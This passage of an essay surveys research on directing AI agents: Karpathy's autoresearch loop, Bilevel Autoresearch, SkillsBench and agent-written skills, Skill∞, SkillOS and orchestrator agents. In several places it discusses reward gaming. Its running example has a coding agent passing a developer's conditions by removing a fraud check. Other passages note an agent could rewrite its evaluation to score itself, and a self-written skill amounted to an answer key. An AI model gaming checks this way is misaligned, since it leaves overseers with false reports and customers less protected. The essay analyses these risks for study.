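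Fan and colleagues tested five fairly small open models and two versions of DeepSeek-V4, so the strongest current models may do better. The models also had to plan and solve in one stretch of reasoning. A harness like Dahal and colleagues', which requires a separate decision about value and cost, might correct the problem, but their benchmarks did not test whether the controller responds to different point values.

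### Where the values come from

Furcy (1999), summarising another chapter of *Do the Right Thing*, reports Russell and Wefald's argument that metareasoning doesn't depend on the subject. The controller needs the expected values of the options but not what the options are about. If this is right, one skill for allocating effort, checking and stopping could serve a payment page, a contract or a set of accounts. This would still be compatible with the Claude Code data, in which people who knew the subject did better, because the estimates have to come from someone or something that knows the work. The accountant, for example, would estimate which mistakes are likely in a month-end script and how much damage each would do.

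An agent could improve some of those numbers by itself. The even chance that the bank supports the feature and the forecast of extra sales from each draft are claims about the world, and with good records an agent might estimate both better than the developer. Whether extra profit is the right measure is a different kind of question, because it depends on what the shop's owners care about. Suppose they also care about customers' privacy, and draft B would send more personal data to the bank. If they consider this as bad as losing $500, B is worth 9 or −1 instead of 14 or 4. B can then no longer beat A, and the test that was worth $200 is worth nothing. The arithmetic is correct in both versions, but it gives no reason to prefer one to the other because the values 10, 4 and 14 come from outside the calculation.

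The formula also needs a penalty for asking a person, which has to be set somehow. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026) trains agents to choose between solving a problem alone and deferring to an expert, and rewards them for succeeding and for using the expert sparingly. This is sensible when the expert's role is to supply answers, because an agent that is usually right should rarely take up an expert's valuable time. But the developer wants to hear about changes to refunds because she is entitled to decide them, even when the agent could predict her answer. The formula assigns no value to a question whose answer the agent can already predict, so an agent that followed it strictly would never ask her such a question.

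## Autoresearch: a research director's instructions in one file

An agent does not need to ask what its principal values if the principal has already expressed it as a number. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published *autoresearch*, a system in which an agent runs machine-learning experiments all night without consulting anyone. A person directs the agent by writing one file, program.md, which Karpathy (2026) calls "essentially a super lightweight 'skill'".

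The agent's task is to improve the training of a small language model. Three files matter:

- prepare.py downloads the data and contains the evaluation. Nobody changes it.
- train.py contains the model and its training procedure in about 630 lines of code. The agent may change anything in it.
- program.md tells the agent how to work. Only the person edits it.

A user opens the folder with a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex and asks it to read program.md. After some setup, the agent repeats a cycle that the *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026) sets out roughly as follows:

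1. Edit train.py to try one idea, and save the change as a commit.
2. Train the model for five minutes.
3. Read off the model's score on the validation text, and log it.
4. Keep the commit if the score improved. Otherwise go back to the previous version.
5. Start again.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. Karpathy fixed the training time rather than the number of training steps so that the agent can compare any two experiments, however much the model has changed. A model that a change has slowed down gets fewer training steps. But results from different hardware are not comparable.

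Karpathy describes his own program.md as a bare-bones baseline that people should rewrite over time to find the instructions that produce the fastest progress. The version in a copy of *autoresearch* modified for Apple computers bars the agent from editing the evaluation or installing packages. The agent should also weigh gains against complexity, so an improvement of 0.001 is probably not worth twenty lines of ugly code, but the same improvement from deleting code is worth keeping. When a run crashes, the agent should fix the error if it is a typo and abandon the idea if it is fundamentally broken.

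The invented skill for the online shop listed when the agent must stop and ask a person. Under the Apple version of program.md, the agent must never stop to ask once the experiments have begun, because the person may be asleep. If it runs out of ideas, it should reread the code, look up the papers mentioned there, or combine earlier attempts that nearly worked.

Karpathy also tells users to disable all permissions, so the agent doesn't wait for approvals. Nothing then enforces the rule against editing prepare.py, so an agent that ignored it could rewrite the evaluation and give itself any score.

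### Validation bits per byte

The score is validation bits per byte, or val_bpb, and lower is better. A language model reads text as tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the actual next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so the loss is small when the model was confident and right. The evaluation adds up the losses over text that the model has not trained on, converts the total to bits, and divides by the length of the text in bytes:

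val_bpb = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Suppose a model splits the 12-byte text "foreign card" into two tokens. It gives the first a probability of 1/256 and the second 1/16, for a loss of 8 bits and 4 bits. The score is the total loss divided by the number of bytes, 12/12 = 1. Another model splits the same text into three tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/64, 1/4 and 1/16. Its average loss per token is lower (4 bits instead of 6), but only because its tokens are shorter. Its total loss is still 12 bits, so its score is also 1. Dividing by bytes therefore lets the agent compare models fairly even if they split text differently.

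### What the loop found

The website Garry's List reproduced the chart of an early run, in which the agent kept 15 changes from 83 experiments. One of the first changes halved the batch, the amount of text the model processes between weight updates, from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000, so the model gets more updates in its five minutes of training.

Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, describes a longer run in which 700 experiments over two days produced 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, its training sped up by 11%. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, also left the loop running overnight on a model for internal company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments.

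Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods laboratories have used for years to tune models automatically. He replied that the older methods were far weaker because they could not write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments or look things up. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Ferreira and colleagues that partly supports each side. Classical tuning methods consistently beat language-model agents on the same computing budget when the search was confined to a fixed list of settings, but the gap narrowed substantially when the agent could edit the code freely.

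Agents have since beaten people at a related task. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents reduce the number of training steps a model needs to reach a target loss. The agents could change only the optimiser, schedules, initialisation and some other settings. After about 10,000 runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus held the record at 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. Prime Intellect found the agents very good at trying many settings and combining known methods, which suits a task where every attempt gets a score.

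### What the person still fixes

Gu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch in Mixed-Integer Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, give a general form for what someone must settle before such a loop can start. They call it a contract, C = (S, E, B, τ). S is the candidate interface, meaning the form that a proposed solution must take. E is the evaluator, B the budget, and τ the stopping predicate, a condition that ends the search. The contract for the shop's payment page looks quite different from Karpathy's:

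| Part of the contract | Autoresearch | The shop's payment page |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate interface (S) | Any version of train.py that runs | Any version of the checkout folder |
| Evaluator (E) | val_bpb on fixed text | A test purchase, the existing tests, then the developer's own reading |
| Budget (B) | Five minutes per experiment | None stated |
| Stopping rule (τ) | None; a person interrupts | The developer is satisfied |

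Within the contract, Karpathy leaves everything to the agent, including what to try next. Gu and colleagues wrote a reusable skill, AutoMIP, to help with that choice for mixed-integer programs. These are optimisation problems where some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send on each route. The agent first writes down five to ten different ideas, and it records its experiments in a tree so that it can return to earlier code. It refines its current idea while that seems worthwhile. When progress stalls, it draws an unused idea at random and restarts from an earlier version that suits that idea.

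Gu and colleagues gave several systems 12 hours on each of 60 unsolved problems from a standard library. A system succeeded if it beat the best known solution or, where there was none, found the first valid one. AutoMIP succeeded on 31 problems, a Karpathy-style loop on 25, and the coding agent Codex, using neither procedure, on 29. On 60 nonlinear problems, AutoMIP succeeded on 52, the loop on 40 and Codex on 45. The loop did worse than an agent that organised its own work, probably because it always continues from its best result so far, which keeps it on one approach. When Gu and colleagues removed the tree from AutoMIP, its successes on a subset of 20 problems fell from 15 to 10.

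AutoMIP solved only two more problems than plain Codex on the first set, but it finished sooner on 24 of the 28 that both solved. It also worked in a second harness, Claude Code, where it solved 12 of 20 problems, compared with 15 in Codex. So a written procedure for steering research can help and can be used with different agents, at least for problems of this kind. This procedure did not require much research judgement. The agent screens out redundant and unworkable ideas, but the skill does not rank the rest. It makes sure that they differ and that the agent eventually gives up on one and tries another.

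### An outer loop that rewrites the search

Karpathy designed his search procedure by hand, and so did Gu and colleagues. Qu and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Autoresearch*, asked whether a model could do this as well. They used the same model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, at every level:

- Level 1 is Karpathy's loop in a narrower form. The model proposes new values for named settings in train.py, such as the batch size, and gets 30 experiments.
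- Level 1.5 reviews the record after every five experiments. It freezes settings that the model has tried repeatedly without success, releases others, and writes advice for Level 1.
- Level 2 steps in after every ten experiments and rewrites the program that runs the search.

A Level 2 session consists of four calls to the model:

1. Explore: read the search program and the results so far, and look for useful methods in neighbouring fields.
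2. Critique: compare these methods with what is going wrong, such as repetitive proposals, and choose one.
3. Specify: describe the new component and where it connects to the existing program.
4. Generate: write the Python code.

The system then tries to load the new code and restores the old program if loading fails. Qu and Lu ran four combinations of levels three times each, starting from a val_bpb of about 1.1. The figures are the decreases in val_bpb.

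| Levels running | Repeat 1 | Repeat 2 | Repeat 3 | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (inner loop alone) | −0.009 | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.009 ± 0.002 |
| 1 and 1.5 (parameter guidance) | −0.000 | −0.010 | −0.009 | −0.006 ± 0.006 |
| 1, 1.5 and 2 (new mechanisms) | −0.065 | −0.011 | −0.058 | −0.045 ± 0.030 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.001 | −0.063 | −0.039 | −0.034 ± 0.031 |

The full system's average gain was five times that of the inner loop alone, and about 4% of the starting score. But its weakest repeat gained only 0.011, no more than the inner loop's best. A standard t-test (Welch's) comparing the two gives a p-value of about 0.17, so the difference could be chance. Three repeats are too few to tell, and Qu and Lu call for at least ten.

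All four large gains came from reducing the batch size to a half or a quarter of its original value. The model first tried a larger batch, which made the score worse. The inner loop alone then kept returning to the same few proposals, with as many as 22 rejections in a row. Level 1.5 froze the batch size after the larger one failed, which also ruled out a smaller one. A rule against changing settings that aren't helping is reasonable for a skill file, but in this case it blocked the best available change.

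Two of the mechanisms that Level 2 wrote seem to have broken the habit. One was a tabu search, which stops the model from returning to settings it has just tried, and the other made the model vary different settings in turn. Both are standard methods, and Qu and Lu had suggested the broad fields to look in in their prompt. The model still had to choose a method that fitted the problem and write code that worked.

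The last row of the table makes the explanation less certain. Two of its repeats found the smaller batch, but according to Qu and Lu's records, the new mechanisms in that group had not been successfully applied or validated. New search code therefore can't explain those gains, and luck may have contributed to the full system's results too. Karpathy's agent also halved the batch early in its run of 83 experiments, without an outer loop, so Qu and Lu may have measured how well an outer loop compensates for a weak inner one. They also did not compare the outer loop with a classical tuning method, and Ferreira and colleagues found those methods strongest when the list of settings is fixed, as it was here.

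People did much of the directing before the experiments began. Qu and Lu adopted val_bpb as the metric and the rule of keeping only changes that lower it. They locked the model's depth, decided when each level would act, and designed the four-call session. The chain of controllers ends at Level 2 because Qu and Lu wrote that level themselves. They also threw out a preliminary run in which a bug had discarded every new mechanism and left the old program running without an error message. Someone looking only at the scores would have thought the method itself had failed.

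Level 2 can rewrite the structure of the search program, so it could in principle change the acceptance rule too. The mechanisms Qu and Lu describe changed only what the model proposed. But the automatic check tests whether new code loads, so a patch that accepted worse results could pass it.

### Whether a closed loop is research

Wang and colleagues object to treating a loop that runs by itself as though it had done science by itself. A system achieves workflow closure when it can go from an idea through experiments to an evaluation with no human stepping in. Scientific closure requires several objectives that don't reduce to one another, validation by something independent of the system, and a way for other researchers to contest, reuse and build on the result. Designers who want a loop to run unattended tend to replace each of these with something cheaper, and Wang and colleagues call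 the replacements collapses:

- Objective collapse: a single score stands in for several aims.
- Validation collapse: the system's own checks stand in for independent ones.
- Acceptance collapse: a score or a document that looks like a paper stands in for criticism and use by other researchers.

Objective collapse makes validation collapse more likely, because a single score is easy to check internally. Validation collapse in turn makes acceptance collapse more likely, because designers who accept internal checks have little reason to seek outside criticism. Wang and colleagues audited 21 systems and found strong objective collapse in 17, strong validation collapse in 15 and strong acceptance collapse in 19. They rated autoresearch and Bilevel Autoresearch as strong cases of all three.

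Qu and Lu's results support the worry about objectives. A smaller batch lowered val_bpb because it fitted more updates into five minutes on one kind of graphics card. It may not help a model that trains for a week, and neither the inner nor the outer loop was designed to check. The score is also noisy. Randomness in training made starting values range from 1.094 to 1.114, a spread about twice the inner loop's average gain. A loop that keeps any lower score will sometimes keep a lucky run. Overgrid, an account of an autoresearch campaign to improve game-playing programs, warns that a loop can "reward the first thing that got lucky on three seeds". That campaign ran 7,776 games and produced useful hypotheses but no program fit to replace the one in use.

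The charge of validation collapse is less convincing. Val_bpb comes from running a model on text it has not trained on, so it doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of its own work. Wang and colleagues exempt FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that search for better programs, because executable evaluators decide which programs survive. The same is true of autoresearch. One possible defense of the distinction is that val_bpb is only an estimate from a sample of text, whereas a program that finds a larger mathematical object has certainly found it. After 700 experiments on the same sample, some changes may survive because they happen to suit it. Karpathy's test on a larger model partly answers this, since the 20 changes together still helped there, but Qu and Lu report no comparable test.

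How much acceptance collapse matters depends on what people claim for the results. Someone who announces a discovery about training needs other researchers to agree, but a script that trains faster is useful without their agreement. Wang and colleagues accept that many builders are careful about this, and they don't want every iteration to wait for peer review. They recommend "autonomous execution under non-autonomous epistemic control", in which agents do the work and can have every part of the contract except E, while tests and people outside the loop decide what counts as a result.

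### A number that people can trust

*Optimizing the Optimizer* (Tsypin, Deshchenya et al., 2026) shows how much thought can go into E. Chemists use geometry optimisers to find a molecule's stable shape, and each step requires a computationally demanding calculation of the forces between atoms. The team had agents rewrite Sella, the most efficient open-source optimiser they tested, to need fewer of these calculations. The easiest way to save calculations is to stop before the molecule reaches a stable shape, so they added a gate that rejects any version whose average energy reduction falls short of Sella's. Another gate rejects versions whose savings don't carry over to a separate set of 465 structures.

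Two agents worked for 66 hours each. Claude Fable 5.1 produced the better optimiser, which needed on average 40% to 73% of Sella's force calculations on four sets of structures not used in the search. GPT-6 Astra's optimiser also saved calculations on three of the sets, but on molecules surrounded by water it needed 19% more than Sella and reached slightly worse results. It had passed both gates, and only a further test designed by people revealed the problem.

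The developer at the shop had an evaluator too, but the agent met all her stated conditions by removing the billing address check. She could now add a gate for fraud, just as Tsypin and colleagues added one for stopping early. They could write what a valid result must preserve as a single inequality, but the shop's interests are harder to list. They include fraud, refunds, privacy and how long customers will put up with a slow page, and somebody has to decide how much each matters relative to the others.

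Mistakes in autoresearch also do little harm. The agent spends five minutes testing a bad idea, then restores the old file, and nobody outside the experiment notices. On a live payment page, a bad idea may drive customers away before any measurement reveals it. Karpathy thinks a swarm of agents can optimise "*any* metric you care about" if it is reasonably efficient to evaluate or has a more efficient proxy. Much of what people do when they direct agents does not meet that condition, because the result takes months to appear or they have not yet worked out what they care about.

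This also explains why an instruction never to stop and ask is reasonable for Karpathy's agent but dangerous for the developer's. Karpathy had put nearly everything he wanted from an experiment into prepare.py before the agent started, so it would have gained very little by asking him a question overnight. The developer couldn't do the same because she discovered part of what she wanted only when she read the agent's changes.

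## SkillsBench: whether agents can write the skills they need

After reading the agent's changes, the developer could write a skill so that the agent leaves the fraud check alone in its next repair, or she could ask the agent to write the skill. If agents wrote good skills, they could build up their own working instructions with little help from her. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written and agent-written skills on the same tasks.

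The current version of the benchmark has 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, natural science, office work and software engineering. Li and colleagues chose them from 400 submissions. Each task has four parts:

- an instruction, written by a person, that states what to produce;
- a sealed-off computing environment that contains the data;
- a reference solution, which proves that the task is possible;
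- a verifier, a script that checks the agent's output and returns pass or fail.

The verifier is deterministic, so the same output always gets the same result and the score doesn't depend on a model's judgment. A curated skill has to explain how to do a whole class of tasks, and Li and colleagues barred skills from containing the task's own filenames, constants or expected outputs.

Across 18 combinations of model and harness, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. One of the largest gains was on a task that used river measurements to find places at risk of flooding. Agents without a skill improvised a statistical method and passed 1.9% of the time. The curated skill specified the standard distribution used by US hydrologists and the function calls for it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

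Ordinary users should expect smaller gains, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and took skills from the top quarter by quality. Even so, the skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, often by prescribing an elaborate procedure where a simple one would have worked.

Short, focused skills also did better than exhaustive ones. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 percentage points, while tasks with four or more gained 10. Skills of compact or standard length added 19.0 and 21.5 points, but the longest added only 0.7. Only five tasks had skills that long, and nobody tested long and short skills on the same task, so the tasks' subjects may explain some of the difference. Li and colleagues advise skill writers to include details that an agent can't infer rather than aim for completeness. For the developer, that would mean writing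 a line about the fraud check rather than a manual on payments.

### Skills that agents wrote for themselves

Li and colleagues tested self-generated skills in three of the 18 combinations, each pairing a model with its maker's own harness. One session read the task and wrote skills for it using skill-creator, Anthropic's skill for writing skills. They instructed this session not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills installed.

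| Skills installed | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | 61.2% (+18.2) | 66.5% (+19.7) | 60.8% (+24.8) |
| None | 43.0% | 46.8% | 36.0% |
| Self-generated | 34.9% (−8.1) | 35.5% (−11.3) | 24.5% (−11.5) |

The first version of the benchmark, from February 2026, reported a much smaller average loss of 1.3 points, the figure Jiang and colleagues cite in their survey. In that version, the agent wrote down what it knew about the task and then solved it in the same session. The models were older and there were 84 tasks. The two figures therefore don't show that newer models are worse at writing skills.

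Li and colleagues read some of the later runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini, the solving agent never opened or mentioned the new skills. In a Claude Code run, the skill-writing session produced a correct 3D file but left it in a temporary folder because the session was not supposed to solve the task. The run then ended before the skill was finished. Neither failure had much to do with how good the skills were.

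Other failures did come from the content of the skills. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the agent wrote in its skill that the coordinates were in millimetres. Both solving agents trusted this and got a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against that assumption. Ten days later, somebody changed the verifier to accept the millimetre reading as well, which makes the example less clear. The best result for a self-generated skill was no more encouraging, because that skill listed the exact items the verifier would check and was therefore an answer key for one task.

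The large losses in the table therefore overstate how badly agents write skills. But it isn't surprising that the skills failed to help, because the same model wrote and used each one. A skill could organise what the model already knew, but it could hardly supply a hydrology convention the model had overlooked.

### Finding a skill among 34,000

In the curated condition, the right skills are already installed. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) consider this too generous in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*. For one flood task, the curated skills give the data source, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting flood days, which together come close to a full solution. The researchers collected 34,198 skills from public repositories and ran 84 of the benchmark's tasks under increasingly realistic conditions.

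| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an order to load them | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, loading left to the agent | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Agent searches a collection that includes them | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches a collection without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Claude loaded all of the curated skills in only 49% of runs when they were already installed. When Liu and colleagues added other skills as distractors, this fell to 31%, and the pass rate fell to 43.5%. Performance fell further when the agent had to search for skills, since even the best search method put only about two thirds of the relevant skills in its first five results. When the collection had no skills made for the tasks, Claude still scored three points higher than it did without skills, while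 the other two models scored slightly lower than they did without skills.

The flood task's instruction at least mentions floods, but no instruction at the shop would mention removing a security check. If Claude overlooks useful skills in half of its runs when the instruction contains good clues, the developer shouldn't rely on it to load her rule about checks when the instruction contains no clues. She could tell the agent to load the skill every time.

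Liu and colleagues also let the agent attempt the task, judge its own attempt and rewrite the skills it had found. This raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the curated skills. Without them, the rate fell from 38.4% to 37.9%. Kimi's pass rate fell from 33.5% to 26.7% even with the curated skills in the collection. Liu and colleagues conclude that refinement multiplies the quality of existing skills rather than generating new knowledge.

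### Skill∞: learning from failed attempts

Agents can gain new knowledge through practice. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) had four agents attempt a practice version of each task with different strategies. Another agent compared the successful and failed attempts and wrote a skill based on the differences. Fresh agents then tried the skill, and their mistakes guided the next revision. With Claude Opus 4.6, agents scored 56.8% on 83 SkillsBench tasks using the resulting skills, compared with 43.6% using curated skills and 29.9% using none.

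In SkillEvolver, the procedure for improving skills stays fixed. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, published in October, let the agent improve that as well. They wrote the procedure as a skill of its own, a "meta-skill", which an agent follows in six steps:

1. Read the record of earlier versions and their scores.
2. Run the current skill on practice tasks and work out why attempts failed, using the logs, the tests and the reference solutions.
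3. Write one or two revised versions. For each, predict the improvement and state what result would prove the prediction wrong.
4. Get each version's score on a validation set.
5. Send each version to a reviewer, a separate agent that has not seen the reasoning behind it. The reviewer rejects versions that change nothing of substance, that agents never load or that nobody could use as written.
6. Choose which version to keep, and continue or stop. The limit is four new versions per skill.

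For example, one task asks for the parts of a 3D scene as separate files, and agents with the starting skill failed every test trial. In the practice log, each part was correct, but a file combining several parts failed a geometry check. The agent traced this to two mistakes, one about which parts belonged together and one about where they sat in the scene. It added a script that handled both, and agents with the new skill passed all five trials.

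Tao and colleagues then had the agent apply the same six steps to the meta-skill. One version of the meta-skill counts as better than another if the skills written with it improve more. The agent noticed that it had been keeping new versions that only tied with the old ones and left the original fault in place, so it added a rule that a tied version must show progress on the failure it was meant to fix. With the final meta-skill, agents kept 54% of tied versions, down from 83%.

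All the results below use GPT-6 Luna in Codex on the same 83 tasks.

| Source of the skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Skill∞ | 60.7% |
| People (curated) | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with its original meta-skill | 55.9% |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5% |
| An automated version of skill-creator | 48.0% |
| No skill | 45.5% |
| Simple self-generation | 42.9% |

Agents can therefore write better skills than people did for this benchmark, at least on average. Skill∞'s lead over curated skills is between three and four tasks out of 83, but it also led with another model (66.5% to 61.2%) and in another harness (56.9% to 53.3%). Curated skills did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. On the nine finance tasks, agents with Skill∞'s skills passed 26.7% of the time, slightly less often than agents with no skill.

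The comparison also favoured the agents, which could practise, read the tests for the practice tasks and revise. The people had to write for a whole class of tasks and leave out anything specific to the tests. With the same opportunities, they might well have regained the lead.

Feedback from the benchmark probably accounts for most of the gap between 42.9% and 60.7%. The verifiers showed which attempts had passed, and the tests and reference solutions helped the agent work out why the others had failed. SkillsBench's contributors supplied an instruction, a verifier and a solution with every task, so people had already decided what each task was for and what would count as success. Tao and colleagues kept the scoring out of the agent's reach so that it couldn't tamper with its score. They accept that their method suits only fields where automatic verifiers are reliable.

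Weaker feedback can mislead an optimiser. *Skill Issue* (2026) describes an experiment in which a judge model scored an agent's work. The score rose even though the skill file was empty, because the judge was responding to how the agent wrote. Other scores were higher for files that contained checkable facts or looked complete. Selecting by these scores favoured documents that a maintainer might publish but that didn't improve the agent's behaviour.

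### SkillOS: training a model to look after skills

A model can also be trained to judge which lessons to keep. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, as a curator for a separate executor agent whose weights stayed fixed. After each task, the curator reads what the executor did and adds, updates or deletes skills in a shared collection.

Training a curator is difficult because it isn't immediately clear whether a new skill was worth keeping. Ouyang and colleagues therefore grouped related tasks and started each group with an empty skill collection. They rewarded the curator mainly when the executor succeeded at later tasks in the group, and gave smaller rewards for valid edits, a concise collection and content that a judge model rated highly.

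On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the executor succeeded 47.9% of the time without skills, 53.1% with an untrained curator and 61.2% with the trained one. The rate was 57.3% when Ouyang and colleagues trained the curator on random sequences of tasks instead of related ones. Much of the benefit of training therefore came from showing the curator how a skill affected similar tasks later. The trained curator also helped executors it hadn't been trained with. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 66.4% to 80.2%, about the same as when Gemini curated its own skills.

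Early in training, the curator mostly added skills, many of them narrow. Later, more of its edits revised existing skills, and the collection came to include general strategies for checking results and handling failed plans. A developer could read and edit these strategies, but the curator's reasons for keeping or deleting a skill are in its weights, unlike Skill∞'s rule about ties, which is written in a file.

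### Skills for doing and skills for directing

The skills in these experiments help agents carry out tasks that someone else has set and a test can grade. The payment repair at the shop would have passed such a test. An agent optimising a skill against the developer's written conditions might have learned to remove the billing address check every time.

Skill∞'s meta-skill includes some directing, since an agent that follows it decides which failure to work on, judges revisions and chooses when to stop. Tao and colleagues' improved version raised the pass rate from 55.9% to 60.7% across tasks in eight fields, which is good evidence that people and agents can write down this kind of directing and reuse it. However, the agent directs the work only toward a higher score on tests it did not choose.

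Reviewing is the part of directing that has been tested most directly. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found instructions to check the output in a third of the 180 skills it examined. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, tested a full review procedure in which a main agent writes the code, a reviewer examines it, and a critic challenges the review before the main agent changes anything. On 105 programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77% both alone and with an ordinary reviewer, and 87% with this procedure. A program enforced the steps in that experiment. For a set of real software faults, Qiu and Gill instead wrote the procedure as a SKILL.md file and left Claude Code to follow it, and it again did better than the alternatives.

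Finding what a human reviewer would find was harder. Qiu and Gill had the agents review 100 real code changes and compared their comments with the human reviewers'. They measured the match with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards agents for finding the humans' points without adding others. The procedure scored 0.457, lower than a single reviewer's 0.495. In one case, the critic found a real bug, the reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill then required the reviewer and critic to settle objections by citing specific code, and the score rose to 0.533. They had found the problem by studying failures on the same benchmark, so part of the improvement may not carry over to other code.

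The experiment used the human reviewers' comments as the answer key, so it measures whether agents notice what those reviewers noticed. That alone could make a review skill useful, but the skill might still miss the shop's fraud check if nothing in the code explained why the check was there.

There is less evidence about skills that set limits. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) found that adding rules to a coding agent's skill changes its behaviour, mainly when the rules name a command or file path that the old skill did not mention. The effect was smaller when agents had to load the skill themselves. The test searched for particular text, so it could confirm that an agent used a required command but not that it obeyed a prohibition or respected a permission. The study leaves prohibitions and permissions to future work, and they include most of the rules the developer would want in her skill,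 such as stopping before a repair removes a check.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a skill for choosing which tasks are worth doing. The AutoMIP skill for optimisation problems helps an agent choose its next idea, but only after someone has chosen the problem. Two other methods begin with a request from somebody else. *Skill-MAS* (2026) describes a skill for organising teams of agents, which divides the request into subtasks and sets success criteria for each. *MetaSkill* (2026) has an agent pick a problem-solving method first and then the skills to carry it out.

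Testing how well an agent chooses tasks would also need a different kind of verifier. In SkillsBench, the verifier checks the output against an instruction, but a skill for choosing tasks would produce the instruction. Researchers could give the shop's list of forty-one faults and requests to two agents, one with the ranking skill and one without, and compare their choices. To learn which choice was better, they would have to ask the owners or wait months for the sales figures, and the owners would first have to decide whether sales were the right measure.

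## Agents that manage other agents

Choosing an agent's next task by hand is manageable with one agent, but with a dozen it may take up nearly the whole day. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Oskar Groth (2026), the only person at the Mac app company Cindori, describes how he handed much of this work to other agents. For most of 2026 he ran several agents side by side that could not see one another, so he copied bug reports from a customer support session into a coding session and tried to remember which agent was changing which part of the code.

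That summer, OpenAI's Codex app began to let one session start others and send them messages. At the end of August, Groth used this to put an orchestrator between himself and the other agents. He wrote the routine down as a skill that each project adopted, with four main rules:

- Each project has one orchestrator, which builds nothing itself. It starts a separate session for each piece of work.
- The title of each session shows what kind of work it is.
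- The title also shows whether the session has something ready for Groth to decide, needs his input or is stuck.
- Sessions report questions and follow-up work to the orchestrator, which brings them to Groth and keeps a list of current priorities.

These rules cover how work and questions move around. They don't tell the orchestrator which features are worth building.

The system has since grown to several levels. Groth calls an area with its own priorities a lane.

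| Level | Responsible for | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Groth | The company | Decides matters of taste, direction and money |
| Company orchestrator | All lanes | Sends new work to the right lane, chases stalled work, writes one morning digest |
| Lane orchestrator | One lane, such as Backdrop or customer support | Takes in Groth's ideas, assigns work, follows it up, brings him decisions |
| Owner | One outcome, such as a bug fix or a new feature | Does the work in its own copy of the code |
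| Reviewer | One proposed change | Examines the change as a fresh agent |

An outcome is "a result worth independently prioritizing and accepting". At the online shop, repairing foreign card payments would be an outcome, but editing one file in the checkout folder wouldn't. The reviewer starts without the owner's session history, so it doesn't inherit the owner's assumptions from it. However, two agents that run on the same model may still make the same mistakes.

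Other developers have written similar routines. Julien Déramond (2026), in *How I maintain my open source projects with Claude agents*, describes a "conductor" session that plans the work on about ten code repositories under written rules and asks him one question at a time. Dan Holloran (2026), in *The Orchestrator That Runs My Repos Is Now Open Source*, published the text file that serves as his orchestrator's program. Since June, the orchestrator has read the issues and the proposed changes in nine repositories five times a day and handed each task to another agent. These are enthusiasts' accounts of their own systems, but they make it hard to deny that people can write down the coordinating part of directing and that agents can follow it.

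### What 5,001 commits measure

In the two weeks from the end of September, Cindori's repositories received 5,001 commits. Backdrop alone received 2,028, more than in the previous five years.

A commit can be any size, so an agent can deliver the same feature in one commit or in thirty. If it introduces a bug and then fixes it, that adds two commits and leaves the app as it was. Groth also says he used to work for a day or more before committing. Part of the increase may therefore come from agents committing the same amount of work in smaller pieces.

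Pull requests, proposals to merge a finished change into the main code, are a somewhat better measure. Backdrop merged 478 in the two weeks, and Sensei merged 662 in five days. If Groth had spent five eight-hour days only reading Sensei's pull requests, he would have had about three and a half minutes for each. Agents must have done most of the reviewing, so the number of merged changes partly reflects how readily they approved them. Sales, crash reports and customer complaints would be better evidence of whether the work was worth doing.

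Groth now considers himself the bottleneck. Déramond planned for this problem from the start and organised his agents around the time he has for review. The software engineer Addy Osmani recommends that agents stop producing work when human review falls behind. He describes how the company Warp sorts incoming issues into four states: ready to implement, ready to specify, in need of information, and waiting. The label triggers the next agent, and the waiting state holds work that no agent should start yet.

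### The skill and the model

Groth used his skill in Codex for about a month. It made it easier to keep tracks separate, but he still often went into individual sessions. He then moved the same workflow to Claude Code with Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 5.5, which began to delegate, follow up and keep track of priorities. He attributes the improvement to the model because the setup hadn't changed.

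Groth's weekly commit counts for Backdrop fit this account. From January to early September he averaged about 10 commits a week. The weekly count rose to between 65 and 92 in his first three weeks with an orchestrator in Codex, and to 1,516 in the first full week with Claude. The skill might explain the first increase and the model the second, but other things changed too. Groth switched harnesses when he switched models, and by then he had a month of practice. Backdrop had also been almost idle over the summer, and one week in March had 144 commits without an orchestrator. A fair test would run both models with and without the skill on the same backlog.

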